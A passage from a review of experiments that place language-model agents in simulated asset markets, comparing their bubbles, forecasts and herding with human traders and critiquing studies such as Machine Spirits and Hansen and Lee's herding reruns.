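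On the invented prices, the model also gave more weight to the fundamentalist strategy the further a rising price climbed above its value. On the real data it did the reverse, giving trend following the most weight just before the dot-com crash, when prices were well above fundamentals. Recall of the episode could explain the difference, and so could particular months in which the index fell. One test would be to use the pattern from the invented prices to predict the weights for each month from 1990 to 2020, then check whether the actual weights differ in ways that memory could explain.

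Bybee faced the same objection to his work on headlines. *Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations* (2023) repeats the comparison for news after September 2021, when GPT-3.5's training text ends, and finds that the model's answers still match the surveys. The new data covered 79 weeks of one survey and five quarters of another, and Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that such small samples cannot separate skill from memory. Bybee's stronger defence is the pattern of the model's mistakes, because a model that simply remembered how share prices had moved should have forecast them better than investors did. But this is not conclusive, since a model that knows the outcome may imitate a forecaster who does not. Lopez-Lira and colleagues warn that researchers could mistake this imitation for a bias.

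Ouyang and Sui acknowledge that they cannot tell whether their agents have human biases or reproduce them from finance textbooks and accounts of the 1988 experiment. They point out that the link between bids and later prices arises only when agents interact, and that the size of the bubbles changed when they told agents to chase trends or avoid doing so. They add that a bubble does the same damage either way. That is a fair point about AI traders in real markets, but the difference matters to researchers who want to use models as stand-ins for people. A model that has only read about bubbles may produce them in well-known experiments but not in others where people would.

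Horton replies that memorisation is not bad in itself. In a game theory exam, he says, a student who has memorised the answers struggles when the payoffs change, but one who understands the material can cope, and he thinks that language models are often more like the second. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* he also argues that having absorbed the findings of social science could be an advantage in a model that only has to be realistic enough. The student comparison suggests testing models on cases that are not in their training text, and the invented prices of Gusella and Vicario come closest to that. In their experiment, the forecast combining GPT-4o Mini's two strategies always moved towards the fundamental value and hardly responded to the latest price change, while people in the positive-feedback markets in Amsterdam forecast quite differently.

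## The view that language models forecast more rationally than people

Language models learn from finance textbooks and academic research as well as investors' posts on social media, so they may pick up both the correct way to value a share and the mistakes people make. Several groups of researchers have concluded from experiments that the models mostly follow the textbook method. Their agents price an asset near its true value and avoid the errors seen in human markets. If this is right, experiments that use such agents in place of people would produce flat prices where people produce booms and crashes.

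### Six models and a share worth 14

Henning and colleagues make the most direct case, because they ran people and models through the same call market, in which a share is worth 14 in every round. The human data came from nineteen markets with 342 participants. For each of six models, all from 2024 or earlier, they ran three markets of 30 rounds. Each of these markets had 20 copies of one model, which did not know who they were trading with. The researchers then judged whether each model came closest to a rational pattern (prices near 14), a human one (bubbles) or an erratic one that fits neither.

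| Traders | Mean squared distance from 14 | Correlation with the average human price path | Closest pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 0.00 | Rational |
| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.05 | Rational |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.1 | −0.40 | Erratic |
| Mistral Large 24.11 | 5.7 | −0.11 | Human |
| Grok-2 | 17.3 | 0.56 | Human |
| GPT-3.5 | 26.4 | 0.49 | Human |
| People | 429.8 | | |

Every model stayed far closer to 14 than people did. Even GPT-3.5, the worst of the six, had a typical gap of about 5, a quarter of the human one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had typical gaps of less than 1. Traders in this market can only quote whole numbers, so with these two models the price was mostly 14 or 15.

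The price paths support the view less well, since Henning and colleagues class three of the six models as closest to the human pattern. Grok-2's price rose and then crashed. Mistral Large formed a smaller bubble and fell below 14 in the last rounds. GPT-3.5's price climbed steadily and never came down, which also happened in a few human markets. Gemini 1.5 Pro's agents did the reverse of what people do, selling the share for well under 14 and bidding it back up as the buy-back approached. By the researchers' own classification, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o fit the "textbook-rational" label they give to language models in general.

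The correlations add little to this. They ignore the size of price movements, so a bubble of 4 can correlate perfectly with a bubble of 40. Mistral Large also counts as human-like despite a slightly negative correlation.

The price climb among GPT-3.5 agents may come partly from the way the market sets its price. The computer chooses the price at which the most shares change hands. If every bid is below every offer, it reports the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest offer, so the price can rise without any trades. Trading among the GPT-3.5 agents almost disappeared towards the end, whereas people usually trade more as the end approaches.

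The paper's figures for GPT-3.5 are also inconsistent. The appendix lists an average price of 16.5 with little variation, which would put the mean squared distance from 14 at about 7, not the reported 26.4. Grok-2 would then be the model furthest from 14. Both GPT-3.5 figures are far below the human figure of 430.

Unlike the agents, people had 20 seconds per round to enter orders and 30 seconds to forecast, and they needed to answer only one of five comprehension questions correctly to take part. Some of the human overpricing may therefore come from haste or confusion. Henning and colleagues ran all the human markets under the same conditions, so their data can't be used to estimate how much.

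The same model can also behave quite differently in nearly the same market. Ouyang and Sui found typical gaps of 4.3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 5.3 for GPT-4o, while Henning and colleagues found gaps of 0.7 and 0.9. Ouyang and Sui's prompt stated the share's value, so ignorance of it cannot explain the larger gaps.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of prices

Henning and colleagues define the forecast error as the price minus the forecast, so a negative error means that the agents forecast too high a price.

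| Traders | Average error, current round | Average error, ten rounds ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.09 | −0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | −2.05 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.14 | −1.23 |
| Mistral Large 24.11 | 0.00 | −2.38 |
| Grok-2 | −0.31 | 0.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | −2.41 | −8.64 |
| People | 1.54 | −0.53 |

In forecasts for the current round, every model except GPT-3.5 did better than people. The appendix gives errors of −1.54 for GPT-3.5 and 1.67 for people, which would make the two about equally wrong, in opposite directions. In forecasts ten rounds ahead, people had a smaller average error than four of the models, but only because their large overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. The standard deviation of these errors was about 25 for people and below 3 for every model.

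The models also had an easier task, because prices in their markets stayed at 14 or 15, while prices in the human markets ranged from 12 to 102. Their accurate forecasts are thus partly a result of stable prices and are not independent evidence that the models were more rational. No model did best in all of the researchers' statistical tests of the forecasts.

GPT-4o's longer forecasts matched textbook theory less well than its prices did. Its average forecast for ten rounds ahead was 17.1, although the average price was 14.9 and each share would fetch exactly 14 at the end. A trader who believed that forecast should have been buying. At 5% interest, a price of 17.1 in ten rounds is worth 10.5 today, and the dividends paid in the meantime are worth another 5.4, for a total of 15.9. The agents expected a rise but did not bid accordingly, so the price stayed near 14.

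### All six models in one market

Henning and colleagues also ran a single market with all six models, using four agents of each, three times. In two runs the price stayed near 14. In the other, a bubble formed that looked like the human ones but had a lower peak, and trading increased near its end, as it does among people. Three runs are too few to say how often such bubbles would occur, but the result fits Saxena and colleagues' suspicion that earlier experiments found stable prices because their agents were so alike.

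Skill made little difference to final portfolios. Average final portfolios ranged from 669 for Grok-2 to 690 for Mistral Large. An agent that never traded would have finished with about 674 on average: 432 from its cash and the interest on it, 186 from dividends and their interest, and 56 from the buy-back. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which priced the share best when they traded only with copies of themselves, came third and fifth. GPT-4o finished slightly below the agent that never traded, though differences of this size may be partly due to luck with dividends.

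### Finance professionals and private signals

Every trader in the call market can calculate what the share is worth, but traders in real markets usually can't, and they learn about an asset partly by watching one another trade. Economists often blame bubbles on herding, which means following other traders regardless of one's own information.

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2026) tested whether models herd. They reran an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino published in 2009. The original participants were 32 professionals from financial institutions in London.

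In this experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal odds. Each trader in a group of eight can receive a private signal, white for 100 or blue for 0, that is right 70% of the time. In every turn, all the traders state whether they would buy, sell or do nothing on each colour. A computer then picks one trader, draws a signal for her and carries out her choice. Everyone sees the trade but not the signal, and the computer adjusts the price before the next turn.

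In one of the two main versions, the computer sets the price at the best estimate of the asset's value given all past trades, taking into account that every trader has a signal. The price starts at 50 and rises to 70 after a first purchase. The next trader should value the asset at about 84 if her signal is white and at 50 if it is blue, so she should buy on white and sell on blue. Traders in this version always do best by following their own signals.

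In the other version, the computer sets prices as if there were only a 15% chance that there is any news for traders to know about, so the price moves more slowly. After two purchases in a row, it is still only about 58. A trader with a signal knows that there is news and that the earlier buyers almost certainly had signals too. She should value the asset at about 69 even if her own signal is blue, so herding is profitable and she should buy whatever the signal's colour.

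Hansen and Lee call a decision rational if the trader would buy on white and sell on blue. They used four models from 2024 and early 2025. The table gives the share of rational decisions.

| Traders | Computer knows there is news | Computer unsure whether there is news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance professionals | 45.7% | 50.9% |
| Average of the four models | 61.0% | 97.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.0% | 100% |
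| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.1% | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97.7% | 100% |
| Nova Pro | 38.3% | 89.5% |

On average, the models followed their own signals more often than the professionals did, and no model herded in either version. The models also never made the outright error of selling on white and buying on blue. Professionals did so in 3.4% of decisions in the version where the computer was programmed to treat news as certain. In that version, however, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Nova Pro followed their signals less often than the professionals did.

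The near-perfect scores in the right-hand column come from a simple rule that ignores earlier trades. In most of their explanations, the agents valued the asset at 70 after a white signal and 30 after a blue one. This rule always leads to the decision that Hansen and Lee call rational when the price is between 30 and 70, and in the second version the price stayed close to 50.

In the first version, the price moved further and the same rule led to mistakes. Once the price had passed 70, agents sold even on a white signal. Others bought at 15.52 on a blue signal because they valued the asset at 30, although the last four trades had been sales. Llama 3, which rarely used the rule and gave more weight to past trades, scored best in this version.

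Rational expectations require a forecaster to take into account what others do, and the models mostly did not. When the computer was unsure about the news, herding was the better choice in 37% of the models' decisions, but they never herded. The professionals did little better, herding in 4% of their decisions, although Hansen and Lee estimate that it was the best choice in about 40%.

Asking the models to maximise their payoff did not help. In the first version, agents given the role of a rational trader who uses all available information followed their signals in 59% of decisions, about as often as agents given no role. Agents given the role of a typical human, subject to greed and fear, followed their signals in 90% of decisions. Making the experimental currency worthless, or worth a million pounds a unit, also changed little.

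A prompt that told the agents when herding is profitable did change the results. In the second version, they herded profitably in 47% of decisions, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units. They still missed many chances, since herding was now the best choice in 82% of decisions, and in 7% they traded against the crowd, which is never the best choice. The result shows that models can act on advice about herding, but because the prompt supplied the answer, it is no evidence that they would work out when to herd by themselves.

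The colours of the signals should not matter to a rational trader. When Hansen and Lee used green for good news and red for bad, the models behaved as before. When they swapped the colours, the share of rational decisions in the second version fell from 98.5% to 50.8%. A quarter of all decisions were outright errors, all made by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which got every decision wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most capable of the four models, made much the same choices with either set of colours.

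Ignoring the crowd may still be good for the market as a whole. Hansen and Lee simulated 100 consecutive trades using the decision patterns from the experiment. Prices approached the asset's true value faster with the models' decisions than with the professionals', even when half of the traders were human. When all the traders herded whenever herding was profitable, prices typically approached the true value even faster, but occasionally a few wrong signals at the start led everyone to trade in the wrong direction and the price never recovered.

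### More capable models as worse stand-ins

Market prices can stay close to the fundamental value even when forecasters are not rational. Muntoni (2025), in *AI Expectations and Market Stability*, studied how models forecast prices from past prices. According to Hansen and Lee, the models' forecasts led to steadier prices than people's forecasts did, and to prices closer to the fundamental value, but these results varied with the temperature and the wording of the prompt. Saxena and colleagues add that Muntoni used older models, and that rational expectations did not describe them well even though they produced fewer bubbles than people.

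These findings are consistent, because agents that always repeat the last price never form a bubble in a positive-feedback market, even though they calculate nothing. A calm market is therefore weak evidence that agents are rational, unless their forecasts or explanations show that they worked out the asset's value.

Newer models seem more likely to behave rationally. Wang, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Human Investors*, found that larger models trade less like people. They call this a paradox of model sophistication, in which models that are better at finance are worse at imitating participants in finance experiments. Saxena and colleagues cite the same work for the finding that recent reasoning models behave as fundamentalists. If this pattern holds, each new generation will be a poorer stand-in for people, and results from 2024 models will understate how much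 newer models differ from them.

Under positive feedback, behaving as a fundamentalist is profitable only if the other traders do the same, and a market of identical reasoning models never exposes them to traders who behave differently.

*Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar tendency towards rationality in individual decisions, based on four models and 24,000 pairings of an agent with a scenario. The models herded only weakly and were less loss-averse than people, giving less extra weight to losses over equal gains. Their disposition effect was close to zero, compared with about 4 percentage points in Ouyang and Sui's markets.

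When the researchers gave the agents profiles, herding and extrapolation rose to human levels or beyond, but the roles that Hansen and Lee assigned had no such effect. The agents therefore behave rationally by default, though some prompts can override this, and it is not clear in advance which ones will.

### A market in which people do well

Bubble experiments make it easy for models to look more rational than people, because people do so badly in them. People do very well in other markets, most famously in Vernon Smith's 1962 experiment, where buyers and sellers who knew only their own price limits reached the competitive price within a few rounds.

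Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, reran Smith's experiment with three models from the same year (GPT-5.4, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, and Gemini 3.1 Pro). Each market had 11 buyers and 11 sellers. Each buyer had a highest price it could pay without a loss, and each seller had a lowest price it could accept without a loss. These limits ran from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. An agent's profit was the difference between its limit and the price at which it traded.

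At $2.00, six buyers are willing to buy and six sellers are willing to sell, so theory predicts six trades a round at that price. If those buyers and sellers all trade with each other, their gains total $7.50. No agent knew the others' limits, so the agents had to find the price through trading.

Struski and colleagues used a double auction, the format of most large stock exchanges, in which buyers and sellers post offers and can accept one from the other side at any time. The computer picked one agent at random up to 300 times a round. That agent could raise the best bid, undercut the best offer, or trade immediately at the other side's price. The researchers ran ten five-round markets with each model.

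| Traders | Price dispersion, round 1 | Price dispersion, round 5 | Trades, round 5 | Share of possible gains, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith, 1962) | 11.8% | 3.5% | 6 | |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6% | 11.7% | 6.2 | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 15.6% | 3.5 | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 28.1% | 4.1 | 72% |

Price dispersion is the typical distance of the trading prices from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00. It fell steadily among people and fairly steadily with GPT-5.4 mini, but rose and fell from round to round with the two larger models. Prices came closer to the predicted price with people than with any of the models. The human figures appear to come from a single session, which is a weak benchmark for ten-run averages, but decades of later experiments with people have also found that prices converge.

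Much of the shortfall came from the way the agents bargained. Most of their new offers improved on the best existing one by a single cent, the smallest step allowed. An agent that does this keeps nearly all of the profit if someone accepts, but bargaining is slow. If the best bid is $1.50 and the best offer is $2.50, closing the gap in one-cent steps takes 100 turns, a third of the round. GPT-5.4 agents usually waited until the gap had almost closed before they traded, and completed only two to four trades a round. The agents knew that a cap on orders would end the round but didn't know the cap's size, so they could easily run out of time.

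Struski and colleagues concede that a higher cap might have brought more trades, but they argue that a market that takes longer to find the right price is less useful in the meantime.

The same habits could therefore look rational under one set of trading rules and be costly under another. In the call market of Henning and colleagues, everyone submits orders at once and the computer finds the price, so an agent gains nothing by adjusting its offer in small steps. Every agent also has the numbers needed to calculate the share's value of 14, and agents that do so and order accordingly keep the price near 14 without needing to learn from one another. In a double auction, no agent can calculate the price of $2.00. The market reaches it only if traders give up some profit to complete a trade and infer something from the offers they see.

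The rules cannot be the whole explanation, however. Gemini 3.1 Pro agents were willing to trade across a gap of about 50 cents, far sooner than GPT-5.4, and their prices were the most scattered of all by the last round. Jia and Yuan also found in 2024 that model agents did not reach the competitive price, and Struski and colleagues note that this earlier experiment used different models and matched bids with offers differently.

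GPT-5.4 also gave away profit in an odd way. Once one side had made its first offer, the first agent to reply from the other side opened at its own limit price in all but one case, so it would make no profit if someone accepted. An agent trying to maximise its earnings would have opened with a price more favourable to itself and conceded later if necessary.

Struski and colleagues were surprised that the smallest model did best, and note that Wang, Xu and Zhang also found larger models to be less like people. They did not, however, design their experiment to test the effect of size. The two studies also found different departures from human behaviour. The reasoning models that act as fundamentalists price an asset more accurately than people do, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fail to find a price that ordinary people find within five rounds.

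## The view that each model has its own way of forecasting

Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents priced a share almost perfectly in one call market, while Llama 3.1 70B agents overpriced one by about three quarters in another. Saxena and colleagues see contrasts like this as the main finding. In *Machine Spirits*, released in April 2026, they argue that each model has its own way of forecasting, so there is no typical language model for economists to compare with people. The title adapts "animal spirits", John Maynard Keynes's name for the moods that drive investors. If Saxena and colleagues are right, the researchers who found human-like models and those who found rational ones may all have reported their results correctly, and erred only in generalising from the models they tested.

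### Fifteen models in the pension-fund market

Saxena and colleagues tested fifteen models from 2024 and 2025 in the 2008 pension-fund market, in which people had pushed the price of an asset worth 60 towards a ceiling they did not know about. In each market, six copies of one model forecast the price for 50 rounds. Seven of the models were commercial ones from OpenAI and Google, which played six markets each. The other eight were models that anyone can download, such as Alibaba's Qwen series and the Allen Institute's OLMO, and they played 15 to 20 markets each.

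The researchers measure overpricing as the gap between the price and 60, divided by 60, so a price of 180 is an overpricing of 2. They report both the average over the 50 rounds and the peak. If all six agents forecast 1,000, the price is 955, so overpricing cannot exceed 14.9. A market counts as a bubble if the price stays above 300, five times the fundamental value, for at least three rounds in a row. For each bubble, they also count how many rounds the price takes to rise from the bubble's start (the point after which the price stays above 60) to its peak, and how many it then takes to fall to half the peak.

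Saxena and colleagues ran two tests of rational expectations. In the first, they measured how fast the gap between the price and 60 grew from the start of each bubble until the first round in which the price rose by no more than it had the round before. They then tested whether the average growth was above 5% a round, the rate at which a rational bubble grows. If it was, they call the bubble speculative.

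The second test, which Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz introduced in 1969, concerns the forecasts. It fits this line to each agent's results:

price = a + b × forecast

If the forecasts are right on average, whether the price is high or low, a is 0 and b is 1. An agent that forecasts 110 when the price is 100, and 550 when it is 500, has a b of about 0.91. Saxena and colleagues call an agent biased if the data rule out an a of 0 and a b of 1. Rational forecasts must be unbiased, but an agent can pass the test without being rational, for instance if it ignores information that would have made its forecasts more precise.

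The table gives results for people and for six of the fifteen models. The timing and growth columns cover only markets in which a bubble formed.

| Forecasters | Markets | Average overpricing | Peak overpricing | Markets with a bubble | Rounds to peak | Rounds to fall by half | Speculative bubbles | Biased forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6 | 2.40 | 12.16 | 83% | 15.6 | 3.2 | 80% | 69% |
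| o3-mini | 6 | 6.17 | 14.21 | 100% | 7.5 | 13.7 | 100% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 3.25 | 14.32 | 100% | 6.6 | 8.6 | 95% | 75% |
| o3 | 6 | 1.42 | 12.50 | 100% | 8.2 | 2.7 | 17% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0% | | | | 81% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0% | | | | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0% | | | | 0% |

Five of the fifteen models formed bubbles. Four of them (o3-mini, o3, Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think) did so in every market, and Qwen3-32B did so in 6 of 15. Three models, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, kept the price at or very close to 60. Gemini 3 Flash forecast exactly 60 in all of its roughly 1,800 forecasts. The other seven formed no bubbles, but at least 79% of their agents were biased, so Saxena and colleagues conclude that rational expectations does not describe them either.

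That conclusion holds statistically, but the test does not measure how large the errors were. GPT-4.1's price differed from the fundamental value by about 2.4 on average, so a prediction of 60 would have been good even though most of the agents were biased. GPT-4o Mini belongs to the same group, but its average difference was about 17, so the same prediction would have been poor.

Random noise around rational forecasts cannot alone explain these seven models' errors. If it could, the agents would err in different directions and their average forecast would be about right. Saxena and colleagues split the squared forecast errors into the spread of the six forecasts around their average and the squared error of the average itself. If the forecasts average 100 and the price is 90, the second part is 10 squared, or 100, however closely the agents agree. In the markets without bubbles, most of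 the error came from the spread, but the average forecasts of these seven models also missed.

Only one of o3's six bubbles counted as speculative, probably because the test had too little data. It stops at the first round in which the price rise fails to increase, and a few uneven jumps cannot establish an average. The other five bubbles are unlikely to have grown at the rational pace of 5% a round. The price peaked at 810 on average, about eight rounds after the bubble began, so at that pace the gap between the price and the asset's value would have had to be about 500 at the start. Most o3 agents were also unbiased, so they forecast the price fairly well while it rose to many times the asset's value. An unbiased forecaster can therefore take part in a bubble as long as the others do too.

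### How distinct the models are

The strongest support for the view that each model has its own way of forecasting is that most models gave consistent results. Every model except Qwen3-32B formed a bubble either in all of its markets or in none. In further runs with three of the models, one from each group, changing the temperature or the memory setting hardly affected their behaviour.

A model's maker is a poor guide to which group it belongs to. Among OpenAI's models, o3-mini produced a huge bubble, GPT-4.1 a slightly unsteady price and GPT-5 Mini an almost perfect one. The Allen Institute's OLMO-Think drove the price to the ceiling in nearly every market, while OLMO-Instruct, from the same family, never formed a bubble. Among Alibaba's models, Qwen2.5-7B never formed a bubble, Qwen3-14B always did and the larger Qwen3-32B sometimes did.

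However, each commercial model was tested in only six markets. A model that forms a bubble in 39% of markets would still go six in a row without one about one time in twenty. This matters little for Gemini 3 Flash, whose forecasts never varied, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o Mini might have formed an occasional bubble in a longer series. The human benchmark also consists of only six markets.

Saxena and colleagues also set a high threshold for a bubble. In the pension-fund market, GPT-4o Mini's price peaked at about 95 on average, more than half above the fundamental value, but none of its markets came close to meeting the threshold. Ouyang and Sui count any round with a price above the share's value of 14 as part of a bubble, and by that standard GPT-4o Mini formed bubbles in both experiments. None of the human markets with positive feedback in Amsterdam would have met the threshold of Saxena and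 colleagues either, although their slow swings are a standard example of people departing from rational expectations.

Saxena and colleagues tested whether their results depended on the threshold by trying limits from 180 to 420 over three, five or seven rounds, as well as a definition based on the average price. All 19 versions sorted the 188 markets in nearly the same way. Models either pushed the price to many times the asset's value or kept it fairly near 60, with little in between. The choice of threshold therefore doesn't affect which models had large bubbles, but the threshold does group small, persistent mispricing with no mispricing.

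### The closest match to people

Saxena and colleagues single out Qwen3-14B as a better description of people than rational expectations. The size of its bubbles supports this. Its price averaged 255, compared with 204 for people, and the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of all prices) was 279 for the model and 214 for people. The shares of biased forecasters were similar.

The bubbles had quite different shapes. Human bubbles took 15.6 rounds to peak and another 3.2 to fall by half, while Qwen3-14B's took 6.6 rounds to peak and another 8.6 to fall by half. An economist using the model to study bubbles would misjudge both how much warning they give and how fast prices fall when they burst.

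The rational alternatives were still further off. A rational bubble follows this formula:

price in round t = 60 + c × 1.05^t

The constant c sets the starting point. Saxena and colleagues tried c = 575, which gives an average overpricing of 2.53, close to the human figure. But this bubble starts at 664 in the first round, although the instructions suggested a price between 0 and 100. Rational bubbles also burst all at once. When everyone knows that forecasts cannot exceed 1,000, nobody rational will hold the asset at a price near that ceiling, because it cannot rise enough to repay them. This lowers the highest price that anyone will pay, the same reasoning then applies to that lower maximum, and the price drops straight to 60.

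The match may be a coincidence, because the researchers picked Qwen3-14B after seeing the results of fifteen models on several measures, and one of so many was likely to come close to the human figures by chance. The o3 model is much closer to people on the speed of the fall, but its agents were far less biased and its average price was much lower. A stronger test would be to choose the closest model in this market and then see whether it also matches people in another.

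### Why some models form bubbles

Saxena and colleagues propose that a model forms bubbles if it is moderately capable and extrapolates boldly. They measured capability by averaging each model's scores on three public tests: Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields), the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, and SciCode (scientific programming).

To measure boldness, they showed every model the same market history and asked for the price in round 8. The price had risen over six rounds from 53.65 to 67.47, in mostly growing steps. A forecaster who repeated the last price would answer 67.47, one who added the latest rise of 3.98 twice would answer 75.43, and one who expected the rises to keep growing would go higher. Each model answered five times, and its score was the average.

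The explanation is that weaker models extrapolate too simply or too cautiously to start a bubble. More capable ones fit a curve or a percentage growth rate to the accelerating price, and their forecasts then push the price up. The most capable models calculate that the asset is worth 60 and forecast 60, no matter how boldly they extrapolate in the separate test.

The agents' explanations fit this account. Saxena and colleagues had another model, Gemma 3 27B, label whether each explanation used non-linear extrapolation and whether it relied on a fundamental value, correct or not. In markets with bubbles, agents often extrapolated non-linearly and rarely mentioned a fundamental value. GPT-4.1 was an exception because it often used non-linear methods but moderated its forecasts as the price rose. On a sample of 200 explanations, Gemma's labels agreed closely with human ones on fundamental value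 and less closely on extrapolation.

An experiment on Qwen3-14B gives better evidence of cause, because users can switch off the model's reasoning without changing anything else about it. Bubbles formed in all 20 markets with reasoning on and in none of the 40 with it off, though 90% of the agents in those 40 were still biased. The researchers then kept reasoning off and added a prompt that asked for non-linear extrapolation, with examples such as quadratic or exponential models. Bubbles formed in 52% of 40 markets. The researchers note that the longer prompt may have changed more than the method of extrapolation, since it also told the agents to take their time and think step by step.

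So thinking longer made this model's forecasts less rational. Reasoning doesn't have this effect in every model. The experiment also included a Llama model and a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1, and neither ever formed a bubble. Ouyang and Sui report that Cartea and colleagues found, in a different kind of bubble game, that more reasoning effort reduced speculation but did not end it. These results would all fit together if reasoning first enables a model to chase trends and later enables it to see through them.

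The capability rule is more tentative, because Saxena and colleagues drew it from the same fifteen models it explains. It also fits poorly with o3, which was OpenAI's strongest reasoning model when it came out in April 2025 and formed a bubble in every market. Some of the larger models, including o3, also recognised the experiment when the researchers asked, which makes the results harder to explain by capability alone.

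Changing only the reasoning setting moved Qwen3-14B from one group to another, which also complicates the view that each model has its own way of forecasting. Forecasting style therefore depends on the model's configuration as well as the model, so a study that doesn't report the reasoning setting leaves out something that affects its results.

### Six different models in one market

In all of these markets, the six agents ran on the same model. Saxena and colleagues also built a market in which each agent ran on a different model. In the single-model markets, Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think had always formed bubbles. The Llama-based R1 model and Gemma had never formed one, but most of their agents were biased. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash had forecast at or near 60. The researchers ran the mixed market 50 times, changing only the random seed.

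| Outcome | Share of the 50 runs |
|---|---|
| Bubble, with most volatility in the first 25 rounds | 30% |
| Bubble, with most volatility in the last 25 rounds | 12% |
| Bubble, with high volatility throughout | 10% |
| No bubble, but some volatility | 18% |
| No bubble and very little volatility | 30% |

Bubbles formed in 26 of the 50 runs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 38% to 66%. In six runs, a bubble formed after a fairly calm first half. Lowering the temperature did not make the outcome predictable. Bubbles formed in 11 of 20 runs at a temperature of 0.3 and in 7 of 17 at 0.7.

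Only two of the six models tended to form bubbles on their own, so the others must have contributed to the bubbles. If GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash had kept forecasting 60, the price could not have passed about 660, even if all the other models had forecast the maximum. Saxena and colleagues observed prices well above that. Models that look like fundamentalists in markets of their own copies can change their forecasts when grouped with other models, as they also did in markets that put one advanced model with five trend followers.

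This is the only mixture in which the researchers found such varied outcomes. In the markets with five Qwen3-14B agents and one other model, bubbles formed every time. Mixing models therefore does not always make a market unpredictable, and nobody yet knows which mixtures do. Henning and colleagues' market of six older models had a bubble in one run out of three, so the result may not be unique to this mixture. Human groups also had different outcomes under identical rules, and in this respect the mixed market resembled the human markets more than most single-model markets did.

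### Newer models and other markets

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the pension-fund market with models newer than Gemini 3 Flash. If the capability rule is right, newer models should forecast 60 there and differ less from one another. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of markets.

In the double auction of Struski and colleagues, the three models from 2026 differed in whether prices favoured buyers or sellers. Buyers' and sellers' limits were symmetric around $2.00, so a higher price favoured sellers. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average price was between $2.18 and $2.26 in every round after the first. With GPT-5.4, it was below $2.00 in three of the five rounds and ended at $1.82. With GPT-5.4 mini, it started at $2.33 and moved steadily towards the predicted price. Between the first and last rounds, the share of possible gains that traders realised rose from 79% to 91%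 with GPT-5.4 mini but fell from 83% to 72% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models newer than those Saxena and colleagues tested therefore still differ from one another, at least in a market where agents cannot calculate the right price.

The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) cites another example. In a simulated stock market called StockAgent, changing the underlying model changed how the market behaved. The survey also describes conflicting evidence on herding. Hansen and Lee's models mostly relied on their own signals, whereas Fin-Bias found that models copy analyst ratings in their prompts. The two studies used different settings, so the conflict may have little to do with which models they tested.

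That is a wider problem for the machine-spirits view. If each model had a stable way of forecasting, a ranking of models from one market should roughly hold in another. The results for GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet show that it does not always hold. Saxena and colleagues showed that models behave consistently within one market design, which does not establish that they forecast the same way in other markets.

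### Do capable models converge?

The most direct evidence against lasting differences between models comes from Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' views. They averaged each model's five answers to each scenario and removed the part that the price gap explained. They then measured how closely the remainders moved together for each of the 21 pairs of models.

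The more capable the two models were, the more alike these remainders were. Capability and whether the two models came from the same company together accounted for 47% of the variation between pairs when the researchers measured capability by people's votes between chatbots' answers, and 58% when they used a test of knowledge and reasoning. Coming from the same company made no clear difference, which agrees with the scattered results of the OpenAI and Qwen models in the pension-fund market. Saxena and colleagues see a distinct way of forecasting in each model, but Ross and colleagues see strong models from different companies becoming more alike.

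The two findings conflict less than they seem to. In the pension-fund market too, the models that agreed most closely were among the more capable ones, and they agreed on 60. The convergence that Ross and colleagues found is also far from complete. They estimate that the models share about half of the variance in the remainders, which averaging over any number of models would not remove, and that the other half is particular to each model.

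Their evidence for the trend is thin. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so a single unusual model affects six pairs, and the statistical tests probably overstate how certain the link is. A weak model whose answers vary at random will correlate poorly with every other model, even if it has no distinctive approach. The scenarios were also one-off questions in which the agents' answers did not affect the price.

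Ross and colleagues ran markets in which an asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 and later fell to 90. The agents saw a noisy signal of that value. In markets made up entirely of one model's agents, all three models tested moved the price towards the true value, but some did so more strongly than others.

| Model | Extra units ordered per dollar of mispricing | Average distance of the price from the true value |
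|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | 2.10 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite would order about 30 units of an asset priced $20 too low, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would order about 23. The most capable of the three models traded most cautiously and left the largest errors. Similarly, the smallest model did best in the double auction. Three models are too few to show that this pattern holds generally.

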